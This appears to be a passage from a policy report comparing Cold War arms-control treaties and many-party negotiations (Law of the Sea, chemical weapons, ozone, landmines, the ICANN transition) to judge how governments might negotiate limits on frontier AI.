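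France and China refused to sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty and continued to test in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. Their absence reduced the treaty's benefit but did not eliminate it, because two countries' tests produced less fallout than five countries' would have. More than a hundred other states signed within months, and the treaty remains in force. The treaty did little to slow the arms race. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground.

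The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) needed far more signatures, since its purpose was to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. Even so, the United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of it. They jointly chaired an 18-nation disarmament committee in Geneva, where they presented identical drafts in August 1967 with the article on inspection still blank. They had already settled between themselves the most sensitive issue, how far the United States could share control of nuclear weapons with West Germany and its other allies.

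The non-nuclear states could still bargain, because a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons would have been pointless without them. They obtained a stronger right to peaceful nuclear technology, a promise from the nuclear powers to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, and conferences every five years to review progress. They also limited the treaty's initial term to 25 years, although the co-chairs had wanted it to be permanent. They did not get a timetable for disarmament or a binding guarantee of protection against nuclear attack.

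Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that members without nuclear weapons don't divert nuclear material to make them. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that the agency can report a violation, but only the UN Security Council can impose penalties. Of the 35 seats on the IAEA's board, 13 go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the full membership elects the other 22. This gives the leading nuclear countries extra influence without excluding the rest.

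The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970. France and China joined only in 1992. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and later tested a bomb. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, still credits the treaty with helping to prevent a rapid spread of nuclear weapons, but notes that it came about 25 years after they first appeared.

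### Two governments and their missiles

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969 with official delegations from Washington and Moscow. The talks soon stalled because the Soviet side wanted to limit only missile defences, while the American side wanted to limit the missiles as well. President Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, bypassed the delegations and negotiated privately with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. In May 1971 the two governments announced that they would pursue both kinds of limit together.

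A year later, Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed a treaty that limited each country to two missile defence sites, and an agreement that froze the number of missile launchers for five years. Each side relied on its own satellites to check on the other. The treaty on defences lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. The freeze expired in 1977, and its intended replacement, SALT II, was never ratified.

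The back channel broke the impasse but undercut the American delegation. Kissinger had indicated to Dobrynin that the freeze could leave out submarine-launched missiles. Gerard Smith, who led the delegation, didn't know this and had been trying to include them. The United States then had to bargain to get them included, and accepted a ceiling of 950 of these missiles for the Soviet Union and 710 for itself. Congress responded with a resolution that called for equal limits in any future treaty.

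The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency study, written before the SALT talks began, found no political compromise in the interwar treaties that had seriously damaged a technical interest. It endorsed a British statesman's view that experts should be "on tap but never on top". The back channel shows the danger of going further and keeping the experts uninformed. Kissinger could move faster than Smith because fewer people had to approve each offer, but the people left out included those most likely to notice what he was giving away.

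At Reykjavik in October 1986, President Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev discussed abolishing all nuclear weapons during two days of talks, joined by their foreign ministers and a few aides. They parted without an agreement because Reagan would not confine his programme of space-based missile defences to the laboratory. The European members of NATO, which depended on American nuclear weapons, learned afterwards how close the two men had come to a deal. The British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, flew to the United States the next month to seek reassurance.

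The Reykjavik summit did help produce the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Reagan and Gorbachev largely agreed at the summit to remove medium-range missiles from Europe and to accept inspections. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting that any such deal depend on limits to missile defence, and he and Reagan signed the treaty that December. It banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them, with inspectors from each side monitoring the other.

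Only the United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty, but they needed other countries to carry it out. Five NATO countries with American missiles on their soil had to admit Soviet inspectors, and East Germany and Czechoslovakia had to admit American ones. West Germany also agreed to scrap 72 of its own missiles, which carried American warheads. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of building a banned missile and complaining that China, which had never joined, faced no such limits.

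### Do numbers explain the results?

The table adds two sets of talks on conventional forces in Europe.

| Negotiation | Who negotiated | Time taken | Outside the deal | How the parties checked | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Three main naval powers, with France and Italy | 3 months | Germany, Soviet Russia | National intelligence | 1922 to 1936 |
| Baruch Plan | A 12-member UN commission | 6 months | Most UN members | A UN authority (proposed) | No agreement |
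| Limited Test Ban Treaty | United States, Britain, Soviet Union | Nearly 5 years; last round 10 days | France, China | Detection from a distance | 1963 to the present |
| NPT | US and Soviet co-chairs, then 18-nation committee | About 3 years from first drafts | India, Israel, Pakistan | IAEA inspections | 1970 to the present |
| SALT I | United States, Soviet Union | 2½ years | All other nuclear powers | Satellites | Defences to 2002; freeze to 1977 |
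| INF Treaty | United States, Soviet Union | 6 years, with a long break | China and others | On-site inspections to 2001 | 1988 to 2019 |
| Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR) | 19 states | 15 years | France | Never settled | No agreement |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) | 22 states | 20 months | Neutral European states | On-site inspections | Russia suspended it in 2007 and left in 2023 |

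The same small group's results can vary widely from one year to the next, which suggests that small numbers are not the main cause of success. The three governments that finished the test ban in ten days had failed to do so for nearly five years. When the United States, Britain and Japan met again in Geneva in 1927 to extend their naval limits to cruisers, they reached no agreement, even though fewer states took part than in Washington. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency study cites a joke from the period about how little interest admirals had in ending naval competition.

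The talks on conventional forces are the best comparison because they involved much the same countries and the same confrontation. The MBFR talks opened in Vienna in October 1973 between 12 NATO members and the seven members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. NATO wanted the Soviet side, which had larger forces, to make larger cuts. The negotiators spent years disputing how many soldiers the Warsaw Pact had in central Europe and ended the talks in February 1989 without a treaty.

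A larger group began new talks the next month and signed the CFE Treaty on 19 November 1990. It set equal ceilings for the two alliances on tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters, and it led to the destruction of more than 50,000 weapons. Gorbachev had changed the Soviet position in December 1988 by announcing that he would withdraw troops and tanks whatever NATO did. He wanted to spend less on the army and no longer insisted on a numerical advantage.

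Other things had changed too. The new talks counted weapons, which are easier to verify than soldiers, and the negotiators could learn from fifteen years of failure. At least at first, the 22 states also bargained largely as two alliances, so there were effectively closer to two parties than 22. The talks survived the breakdown of this arrangement. The Warsaw Pact was falling apart by 1990, and East Germany had ceased to exist before the signing. The comparison shows that 22 states can move quickly when the strongest of them want an agreement, though it doesn't prove that 193 could have done the same.

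Studies of treaties tend to make small groups look better than they are. Suppose governments attempt 40 small negotiations and ten produce treaties. A historian who examines only the treaties will find a small group behind each success and miss the 30 that failed. Talks that governments considered but never opened leave even less evidence. Wasil and colleagues studied five arrangements, covering nuclear safeguards, US–Russian missile cuts, chemical weapons, biological weapons and exports of sensitive technology. They examined violations in each case, which is useful for designing new agreements. But governments reached agreement in all five cases, so studying them cannot establish how they differ from the agreements that governments failed to reach.

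Small groups may also get the easier problems. The United States and the Soviet Union could limit long-range missiles by themselves because they owned nearly all of them. Problems that need a hundred governments go to large negotiations, so the low success rate of those negotiations may partly reflect how hard their subjects are.

Negotiators can make success even more likely by leaving out whatever a party most wants to keep. The Washington treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, the test ban allowed underground explosions, and the NPT let five countries keep their arsenals. SALT froze the number of launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, and both sides then put several warheads on their missiles. The INF and CFE treaties are more impressive because the parties destroyed weapons they had recently considered essential. Both treaties came at the end of the Cold War,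 when the Soviet leadership was revising its view of what it needed.

### Do agreements come only after the weapon?

Every treaty in the table limited a kind of weapon that already existed. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht expects the same of AI. He argues that governments will almost certainly fail to agree on meaningful controls before the most powerful systems arrive, because their interests don't align and no institutional design, however clever, will change that. He notes that the naval arms race continued for years after the First World War despite its cost, and that the parties reached a deal only when Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need of more ships. His other main example is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which came long after the danger of nuclear weapons was plain.

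Leicht adds a reason specific to AI, which is that governments are still revising their views of how much it matters, and negotiations take long enough for those views to change midway. He points to the European Union's AI Act, which began as a technical law on product markets. When AI became politically important, ministers and heads of government took over from the officials who had struck the early compromises, and the law nearly failed. A treaty that diplomats began in order to deal with deepfakes and copyright could run into the same trouble once their leaders came to see it as a matter of military power.

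Most of the cases fit his account. The test ban followed hundreds of explosions and a crisis that could have led to nuclear war. The INF Treaty followed the deployment of the missiles it banned. The Baruch Plan, an attempt to control the bomb before a second country had it, failed.

There are exceptions, though. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit before anyone had stationed one there, and the SALT treaty on missile defences stopped both countries from building nationwide systems that neither yet had. In both cases, governments gave up systems they doubted would work or feared in a rival's hands more than they valued in their own. The NPT is harder to classify because five countries had already tested the bomb, but it prevented the spread of that capability to other states, nearly all of which could not yet have built one. An AI agreement could likewise come too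 late to restrain the leaders but still be early for everyone else.

Leicht expects crisis summits at which heads of government decide late at night, with hastily assembled advisers, how to respond to whatever has just gone wrong. If he is right, the terms may largely be left to a few elite negotiators by default. He shows little enthusiasm for this, and cites the Treaty of Versailles as a warning of what leaders can do when anger is high and they sideline their experts. He advises preparing now by writing short proposals that leaders can adopt in parts and by making sure that likely mediators such as Switzerland, India and Qatar understand AI before they are needed.

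Waiting has worked tolerably well for weapons that governments can scrap. The naval powers broke up ships they had already built, and the parties to the INF Treaty destroyed missiles they had already deployed. A government that waits until a dangerous AI model has been published can't do the same, because nobody can recall the copies.

### Where the nuclear comparison holds and where it fails

AI resembles nuclear technology in some of the ways that matter for negotiation. A few powers lead, each worries that its own restraint would help a rival, and the same knowledge has peaceful and military uses. Some inputs are physical and scarce, and McNamara suggests that governments could track AI chips much as they track weapons-grade uranium. It is also somewhat encouraging that in 1946 the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, formally proposed placing them under international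 control. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that a sufficiently frightening technology can lead governments to adopt ideas as official policy that would normally seem naive, although the 1946 proposal did not result in a treaty.

The most obvious difference is that private companies develop most AI, whereas states funded and controlled nuclear technology in its first decades. Hughes could offer to scrap battleships because they belonged to his government. To promise China a pause in AI development, a US president would first need the legal power to stop companies that had not agreed to one. McNamara sees a further problem in that many leading AI experts have a financial interest in what the rules allow, while scientists on government payrolls helped to design the nuclear rules.

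Software is also much easier to copy than a missile. Once INF inspectors had watched a crew burn or crush a missile, it was gone, but a company could delete a model in front of inspectors and keep another copy on a drive elsewhere. Moral disapproval has helped to discourage the spread of nuclear weapons, which are difficult to build even for a government that ignores it. McNamara doubts that such disapproval would be enough for a technology that others can reproduce once the first developer has done the hard work.

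AI changes faster than the weapons that past treaties covered. The Washington treaty required a conference after eight years to consider new technology, but training computation grew from GPT-2's level to GPT-4's in half that time. Limits can fail even when technology changes more slowly. Under SALT, both sides kept to the agreed number of launchers while their warheads multiplied. A rule based on training computation could fail in the same way if developers found another route to the same capability.

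Zaidi and Dafoe also point to a difference in military incentives. Extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can be sure of retaliating after an attack, so two rivals can settle for rough equality. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being worth having. If there is none, the leading country gives up more by agreeing to a limit, and a country that is behind has more reason to fear that the limit will make its disadvantage permanent. Another difference is that every negotiator in 1946 knew what the atomic bomb had done to Hiroshima, while the worst dangers that people attribute to AI are still predictions.

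Checking compliance may be the hardest problem. Wasil and colleagues conclude that strong verification is essential. Their clearest evidence is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. The Soviet Union violated the convention by running a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency study, however, found little connection between compliance and the amount of supervision in the interwar treaties. Both findings can be true, because inspectors matter most where outsiders cannot otherwise tell forbidden activity from permitted activity. A foreign navy could see a battleship from outside the shipyard, but a laboratory that breeds dangerous microbes can look like one that makes vaccines.

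AI falls into the second group, and its civilian value means that inspection would put more secrets at risk. Countries could open their nuclear plants to the IAEA partly because the plants stood apart from the rest of the economy and the armed forces. West German officials worried in 1967 about industrial espionage by Soviet inspectors, but most of what those inspectors could learn concerned nuclear energy. An inspector with access to a leading AI model might learn how it works, what its maker plans to sell and how the armed forces use it. The United States rejected a verification scheme for the biological weapons treaty out of concern for companies' confidential information, and AI companies have at least as much to protect.

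Negotiations over weapons in space may therefore be a better guide than those over nuclear missiles. In 1978 the Carter administration set out to ban anti-satellite weapons. Many ordinary spacecraft could also attack satellites, and Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the US Space Shuttle, which Washington regarded as civilian. Inspections could have settled such questions, but they would also have exposed the satellites that both countries' armed forces relied on. The two governments never agreed on a ban, though during the same period they signed a treaty on missiles, which satellites could count.

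A limit on building very large data centres would partly resemble the limit on battleships, because both are conspicuous and slow to build. A limit on what developers train inside them would be closer to the ban on satellite weapons, where two negotiators who both wanted a deal could still find no way to check it that either could accept.

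## What have many-party and multi-stakeholder negotiations achieved?

Governments have used negotiations with dozens or hundreds of participants to divide up rights over the oceans, ban chemical weapons and landmines, and phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Engineers, companies and user groups have also joined governments in deciding who oversees the internet's system of names and numbers. Supporters of a broad process for AI can cite all of these examples, but taking part in a negotiation does not guarantee a share in its decisions.

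### Consultation and shared decisions

When governments consult, they ask firms, experts or campaigners for their views and then decide among themselves. In a shared decision, some of those other groups have formal power over the outcome, such as a vote or the right to withhold approval. If every government in the room supported a text and everyone else opposed it, the text would pass after a consultation but might not in a shared decision.

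Outsiders can still have much influence through consultation. Chemical companies helped work out how inspectors could visit their factories, and campaigners did more than most governments to bring about the landmine ban. But only states adopted those treaties, so both negotiations were multilateral. In the internet case, non-state groups approved the terms alongside governments, which makes it the better test of multi-stakeholder decision-making.

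### Bringing everyone in from the start

The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea opened in December 1973 and adopted a convention in April 1982. About 160 states took part. They had to settle fishing rights, navigation, pollution, offshore oil and the mining of the deep ocean floor. They agreed to treat these as a single package, so a state could not accept some parts and refuse others.

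The package made trades possible. Coastal states wanted the resources far from their shores, and they got exclusive rights to resources out to 200 nautical miles. The American and Soviet navies wanted to keep sailing through narrow straits, but the territorial sea of 12 nautical miles that most states favoured would have put more than 100 straits within territorial waters. The navies got a right of passage through straits that coastal states cannot suspend. Developing countries got an international authority that would license seabed mining and share the proceeds.

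Small groups did much of the drafting, and committee chairs wrote the working texts, so 160 delegations did not have to edit every sentence together. The conference also put off voting for as long as it could. But a state that strongly dislikes one part of a single package has a reason to reject all of it. After Ronald Reagan became president in 1981, the United States objected to the mining rules, which would have required companies to sell their technology and allowed later amendments to bind the country without its consent. The conference adopted the text by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States was one of the four that voted against it.

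The convention took effect only in November 1994, after governments rewrote the mining rules to meet most American objections. The US Senate has still not approved it. The convention has about 170 parties, and most ships and fishing fleets operate under its rules. The US Navy also relies on the navigation rules, because the US government accepts them as customary law. Great powers comply less when they care about the result. China, a party to the convention, rejected a 2016 arbitration ruling against its claims in the South China Sea. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining the international seabed under American law, without waiting for the international authority.

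The Chemical Weapons Convention took longer still. Diplomats in Geneva began to discuss a ban in 1968, and the Conference on Disarmament, which had about 40 members and worked by consensus, finished the text in 1992. For most of that time the United States and the Soviet Union, which held nearly all the world's chemical weapons, could not agree on inspection. In 1987 the Soviet Union accepted the principle of inspections at short notice. In 1990 the two countries agreed to destroy most of their stocks, and in 1991 the United States gave up its demand to keep a small reserve. The conference finished the text the following year, which suggests that these two countries had caused most of the delay.

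The negotiators also had to deal with a large civilian industry, because some ingredients of nerve agents are used in pesticides, plastics and ink. Companies feared that inspections would expose their trade secrets. American, European and Japanese industry associations advised the negotiators for years, and in 1989 officials from more than 60 countries met company representatives in Canberra. Several governments held practice inspections at working plants to learn what inspectors needed to see and what companies could keep hidden.

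The final treaty applies its strictest rules to chemicals with few peaceful uses and lighter rules to chemicals that industry makes in bulk. A government whose site is being inspected may cover equipment or restrict access to some rooms, provided that it tries to satisfy the inspectors in another way. Officials alone would have struggled to design these rules because they did not know which details of a factory were commercially valuable.

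The companies also helped with ratification. When the treaty reached the US Senate in 1997, the main American chemical association lobbied for it. The treaty requires members to restrict trade in certain chemicals with non-members, and the association estimated that staying out could cost American firms up to $600 million a year in sales. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26.

The convention now has 193 parties. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan never signed, and Israel signed but has not ratified. By July 2023 the members had destroyed all the chemical agents they had declared, roughly 72,000 tonnes, although the United States finished 11 years after the last deadline. Syria went on using chemical weapons after it joined in 2013, and Britain blames Russia for a nerve-agent attack on British soil in 2018. No member has ever used its right to demand a challenge inspection, which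 can take place at short notice anywhere in another member's territory.

Companies can also use their expertise to stop an inspection scheme. The American drug industry opposed routine visits to its laboratories under the proposed inspection scheme for biological weapons. The United States rejected the scheme in 2001, after more than six years of talks. Chemical companies had similar worries about secrecy, but they had spent years shaping rules they could accept, and they stood to lose export sales if the United States stayed out of the chemical weapons treaty.

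### Starting with the willing

The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer began with a smaller group and weaker terms. In December 1986, governments started negotiating limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Nine months later, 24 countries and the European Community signed a text that would halve CFC use by the end of the century. It could take effect once 11 countries responsible for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so a small country could not delay it.

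The negotiators expected the science to change and made the limits easy to tighten. Once a chemical is on the list, a two-thirds majority of the parties can bring forward its phase-out date, and the new date binds every party without further ratification. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which applies only to countries that ratify it. In 1990 the parties decided to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for rich countries to 1996.

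Members restricted trade in the listed chemicals with non-members, which gave outsiders a reason to join. Poorer countries also had ten more years to comply, and from 1990 a fund paid their extra costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after securing the fund. By 2009 every UN member belonged. The parties have eliminated about 99% of the chemicals they set out to ban.

This is close to the staged approach that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom later recommended. It also worked because the leading producers could switch to other products. DuPont, the largest CFC maker, supported international limits in 1986 and expected to sell the substitutes. Compliance was fairly easy to check from a distance. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The authorities there cracked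 down, and the emissions fell.

The landmine ban negotiations were even more selective. In May 1996, consensus talks that included the United States, Russia and China produced new restrictions on landmines but no ban. That October, Canada invited sympathetic governments to Ottawa, where its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by asking them to come back and sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines before the end of 1997. Fourteen months later, 122 states did so.

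Austria wrote the first draft of the treaty, and a group of mostly small and medium-sized states steered the negotiations. Governments had to accept the aim of a total ban before they could participate fully. At the final conference in Oslo, participants could decide by a two-thirds majority instead of consensus. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of more than 1,000 organisations, had a seat and could speak but not vote. When the United States asked for an exception for Korea and a delay of several years, the others refused. Under a consensus rule, the United States could have blocked the treaty until it got the exception.

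The treaty bans members from using, making, storing or transferring anti-personnel mines, and gives them four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear mined land. Members have destroyed more than 55 million mines. The treaty created no permanent inspectorate, but the campaign partly fills the gap by publishing a yearly report on every country's conduct.

The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, and Russia has laid mines across large areas of Ukraine since 2022. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided in 2025 to leave the treaty because of the threat from neighbouring Russia, which it does not bind. Countries with no plans to build a type of AI model could agree to ban it just as quickly, but they might reconsider if a rival outside the ban deployed such a model against them.

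### How Washington gave up its internet contract

Every device on the internet has a numerical address, and the domain name system lets people use names instead. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit founded in California in 1998, coordinates this system. From 2000 it also performed three technical tasks under a contract with the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department. It processed changes to the root zone (the master list of endings such as .com and .uk), allocated blocks of addresses to five regional registries, and kept a public record of the codes that internet software uses.

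NTIA's *IANA Stewardship Transition Proposal Assessment Report* (2016) described the agency's role as "limited and clerical". NTIA checked that ICANN had followed the agreed procedure for each change to the root zone, then authorised another company, Verisign, to make it. But NTIA could award ICANN's contract to another organisation, which gave ICANN's board a reason to behave well. The Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance* judged that the contract arguably gave the United States more influence over ICANN than any other government had. Other governments resented the arrangement, especially after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013.

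On 14 March 2014 NTIA announced that it would give up its role if the internet's users, companies, engineers and governments could design a replacement. The plan needed broad support and had to keep the system secure, open and useful to its customers. NTIA also said it would reject any plan to replace it with a government-led or intergovernmental body. Some governments had long wanted to move these functions to the UN, and this condition ruled out that option, the most contentious one, before the discussion began.

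The participants divided the work in two, with one set of groups deciding who would supervise the three technical tasks. The engineers and the regional registries made few changes and relied on agreements that would let them eventually move their work to another operator. The domain-name groups had a harder time. They proposed that a new subsidiary of ICANN do the work, with regular reviews and a procedure for replacing it. They accepted this only on condition that ICANN itself became more accountable, as ICG's *IANA Stewardship Transition Proposal* recorded. ICANN's board therefore could not end American supervision without accepting new limits on its own power.

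A second body, the Cross Community Working Group on Enhancing ICANN Accountability, had to design those limits. Six of ICANN's constituent bodies set it up. They represented businesses and others with an interest in generic domains such as .com, managers of national domains such as .uk, the address registries, governments, ordinary users, and security experts. Each body could appoint two to five members, and anyone else could join as a participant.

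According to CCWG-Accountability's *Supplemental Final Proposal on Work Stream 1 Recommendations* (2016), the group had 28 members and 172 participants, held more than 220 calls or meetings, ran three public consultations and exchanged over 13,900 emails. NTIA estimated that the whole transition took more than 26,000 hours of work, or about 13 years for one person working full time. Joining a formally open process is free, but somebody has to pay for the participants' time, and the people best able to attend were probably those whose employers had an interest in the result.

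### How the group judged consensus

ICANN's *Cross Community Working Group (CCWG) Charter* defines "full consensus" as a position nobody objects to, and "consensus" as one that most people support and a small minority opposes. The co-chairs decided which applied. Participants could speak at every meeting, but only the appointed members counted when the chairs tested for consensus. The chairs could take occasional polls but could not treat them as votes. They had to publish any minority objections, and the proposal then went to the six bodies for approval.

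The charter does not define a small minority, which left much to the chairs' judgment in the last days of the work. Eberhard Lisse, who manages Namibia's .na domain and was one of the 28 members, filed an objection. By his account, the board complained about an agreed provision after the group had finished its text. The co-chairs reopened the matter on a conference call on 23 February 2016, held a vote in which a staff representative and 11 board members took part, and deleted the provision because a "broad majority" wanted it gone. The charter has no such category, and it excludes the board's liaison and the staff representative from consensus decisions. If Lisse's account is accurate, people whom the reforms were meant to constrain helped decide their content.

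Lisse also argued that the proposal as a whole lacked consensus because a member from each of five bodies had filed a minority statement, but this overstates the opposition. The address registries' member explained that the registries relied mainly on their own contract with ICANN, and did not object to the plan. That leaves four critics among 28 members, and some of the four disliked only particular clauses.

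The most serious dispute concerned governments, which advise ICANN through its Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC). The board may reject the committee's advice only after trying to find a solution that both can accept. Some participants feared that the committee would start deciding by majority vote and draw the board into quarrels between states. The group therefore proposed that the board should have to seek such a solution only if no government had formally objected to the advice, and that it would need a 60% vote to reject that advice, down from two-thirds in an earlier draft. The governments would also have no say when the other bodies challenged the board for following such advice.

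Both sides complained. Olga Cavalli, a member appointed by the governments' committee, called the result "winner takes all", and 16 governments, including France, Brazil and Russia, supported her statement. Robin Gross, from the body for generic domains, thought the plan gave governments far too much power and accused a few of them of exploiting everyone else's wish to finish quickly. In March 2016, GAC (2016) reported that its members supported 11 of the 12 recommendations. They had no consensus on Recommendation 11 or on the restriction of their voting rights, but they did not object to sending the proposal to the board.

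Governments that would not endorse the plan still let it go ahead. The 16 dissenters were about a tenth of the committee's 162 members, and none of them could have stopped the system from working by withholding support. A similar method would be risky in a negotiation on frontier AI, because a chair could reasonably call two dissenters out of 162 a small minority even if they were the United States and China, and an agreement without those two would not work.

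### The powers over the board

Before the reforms, ICANN's directors could change the corporation's bylaws by a two-thirds vote without consulting anyone. The new plan created an "Empowered Community", a legal association under Californian law that acts on the instructions of five of ICANN's constituent bodies, including the governments' committee. Its powers are listed below, with the thresholds the working group proposed.

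| Power | Support needed |
|---|---|
| Reject a budget, strategic plan or operating plan | Four of the five bodies |
| Recall the entire board | Four |
| Reject a board decision on reviews of the technical tasks | Four |
| Approve changes to the fundamental bylaws, or the sale of nearly all of ICANN's assets | Three |
| Reject changes to the ordinary bylaws | Three |
| Begin a binding independent review | Three |
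| Remove one director | Three, or a three-quarters majority in the body that nominated the director |

In nearly every case, two objections block the use of a power. The process usually starts when someone petitions one of the five bodies. If that body agrees, it needs support from at least one other, or two others to recall the whole board. ICANN then holds an open forum where the board and its critics try to settle the matter. If they fail, the five bodies have 21 days to decide. A board that ignored the result could face mediation, an independent review, removal and finally a court order in California.

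These are real consequences, which many international organisations lack, but the public does not hold the powers directly. An internet user unhappy with ICANN has to persuade one of the five bodies to act, and then persuade others. Digital Watch's *CCWG accountability* records that people at one session questioned whether the arrangement would let any interested stakeholder hold ICANN to account. The Empowered Community has approved several changes to the fundamental bylaws since 2017, but it has never recalled the board. That may mean the threat of recall is working, or that four bodies with different interests are unlikely to agree to use it.

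The transfer took place on 1 October 2016, a year after the original target. Senator Ted Cruz and other Republicans had tried to stop it in Congress, and four US states asked a federal court to block it, but the judge refused on the last day of the contract. To meet even that date, the working group had postponed several hard subjects to a second stage, including transparency, staff accountability and which law should govern disputes. Some participants worried that ICANN would lose interest in these once the US government gave up its role, so the group asked for a bylaw requiring the board to consider the remaining proposals. The second stage ended in 2018, about a year later than planned.

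### What did breadth add, and what did it cost?

| Case | Time to agree | Participants | Strength of terms | Main absentees | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law of the Sea | 9 years; 21 to take effect | About 160 states | Binding, with tribunals | United States | Good in daily use; China rejected a major ruling |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | About 24 years | About 40 states, with industry advice | Total ban with inspections | Israel, Egypt, North Korea | Declared stocks destroyed; some members accused of use |
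| Montreal Protocol | 9 months | 24 first signatories and the European Community | Modest, then nearly total phase-out | None today | Very good, with one large known lapse |
| Landmine ban | 14 months | 122 first signatories, with campaigners in the room | Total ban, no inspectorate | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan | Good until five members chose to leave |
| ICANN transfer | 2 years; 2½ to take effect | Hundreds of people from ICANN's constituent groups | Enforceable in court | None that could block it | Powers in place but little tested |

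Including more parties helped most where outsiders knew something that governments did not. Chemical firms knew which parts of a plant they could safely open to inspectors, and the internet's engineers knew which parts of the system nobody should change. After the landmine treaty took effect, campaigners tracked compliance in countries where no official inspector would go. Governments could have learned much of this through consultation alone.

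Participation also made it more likely that people would carry out the terms. The chemical companies lobbied for the treaty they had helped to design, and the registries that signed contracts with ICANN were the ones that would have to work with it. The effect on legitimacy is harder to measure. ICANN's supporters could tell Congress that a wide range of people wanted the transfer, which would have been less convincing if NTIA and the board had written the plan alone. But the 16 dissenting governments had also taken part, and that did not persuade them that the result was fair.

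The table shows no simple link between the number of parties and the speed of a negotiation, although delay is usually said to be the main drawback of including many. The landmine ban involved far more states than the chemical weapons talks and took a fraction of the time. The difference was that reluctant powers could block the chemical weapons talks but not the landmine ban. The governments in Geneva waited for Washington and Moscow and got a chemical weapons treaty that both joined, while those in the Ottawa landmine talks went ahead and got a stricter treaty without either country. A holdout can therefore delay a broad negotiation or stay out of the treaty. The seabed talks had both problems, since governments weakened the mining rules to suit the United States and it still stayed out.

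A high-stakes settlement can still be possible when many stakeholders take part. Large groups seldom bargain as hundreds of separate parties. States form blocs, chairs write the drafts, and ICANN's many participants act through five bodies when they use their powers. The decision rule also matters. If each of the five bodies has an independent 90% chance of supporting a measure, it will pass 59% of the time when all five must agree and 92% of the time when four are enough. Requiring only four votes helps only if the group can manage without whichever member refuses.

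The ICANN transfer is weaker evidence that many stakeholders can settle high-stakes terms than the size of the process suggests. A mistake could have disrupted the internet, but a failure to agree would not have, because NTIA could have extended the contract for up to three more years. If talks on limiting frontier AI broke down, by contrast, the companies would keep building it. No participant in the ICANN process had to give up a military advantage or a profitable product, and the US government had itself offered the transfer, set the conditions and kept the final say.

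These five cases show that large groups can reach agreement, but not how often they do. Because all five succeeded, they make broad negotiations look better than they are, as famous arms treaties do for small ones. The biological weapons talks ended without agreement, and at the Copenhagen climate conference in 2009 about 190 countries failed to adopt a binding treaty. The leaders of the United States, China and a few other countries wrote a short political accord there, but the full conference declined to adopt it.

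### Did any of them constrain a great power against its will?

None of the five clearly did. The United States refused the seabed rules that would have affected its mining companies. The United States and Russia destroyed their chemical weapons, but both had decided before the treaty was finished that they could do without them. The major military powers that wanted to keep landmines stayed outside the ban. ICANN's new powers apply to the corporation's board, and the US government gave up its contract willingly.

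The ozone treaty comes closest. Britain and France, which had large CFC producers, resisted deep cuts in 1987 but later accepted a complete phase-out. The United States, which had already banned most CFC spray cans at home, was pressing for a treaty, and members of Congress were proposing trade restrictions on countries that refused to act. Stronger scientific evidence then appeared, and producers developed substitutes. These developments, rather than the number of countries negotiating, changed the British and French position. The Soviet Union obtained an exception for factories it was already building.

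Small negotiations have not passed this test either, since the great powers accepted naval and missile limits by choice. Substitutes made limits on CFCs easier to accept, but Britain and France would probably have held out longer if the strongest country in the talks had sided with them.

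## What have small groups agreed on AI so far?

The United States and China reached understandings on AI at four summits between November 2024 and November 2026. They agreed to hold talks, to set up a channel for reporting incidents and, according to the United States, to keep people involved in military decisions. Six American companies also signed an accord with the White House in September 2026. None of these agreements limits how capable AI systems may be.

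### Human control of nuclear weapons

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024), the American delegation came from the White House and the State and Commerce departments. China sent officials from its foreign ministry, four economic and technology agencies, and a Communist Party foreign affairs office.

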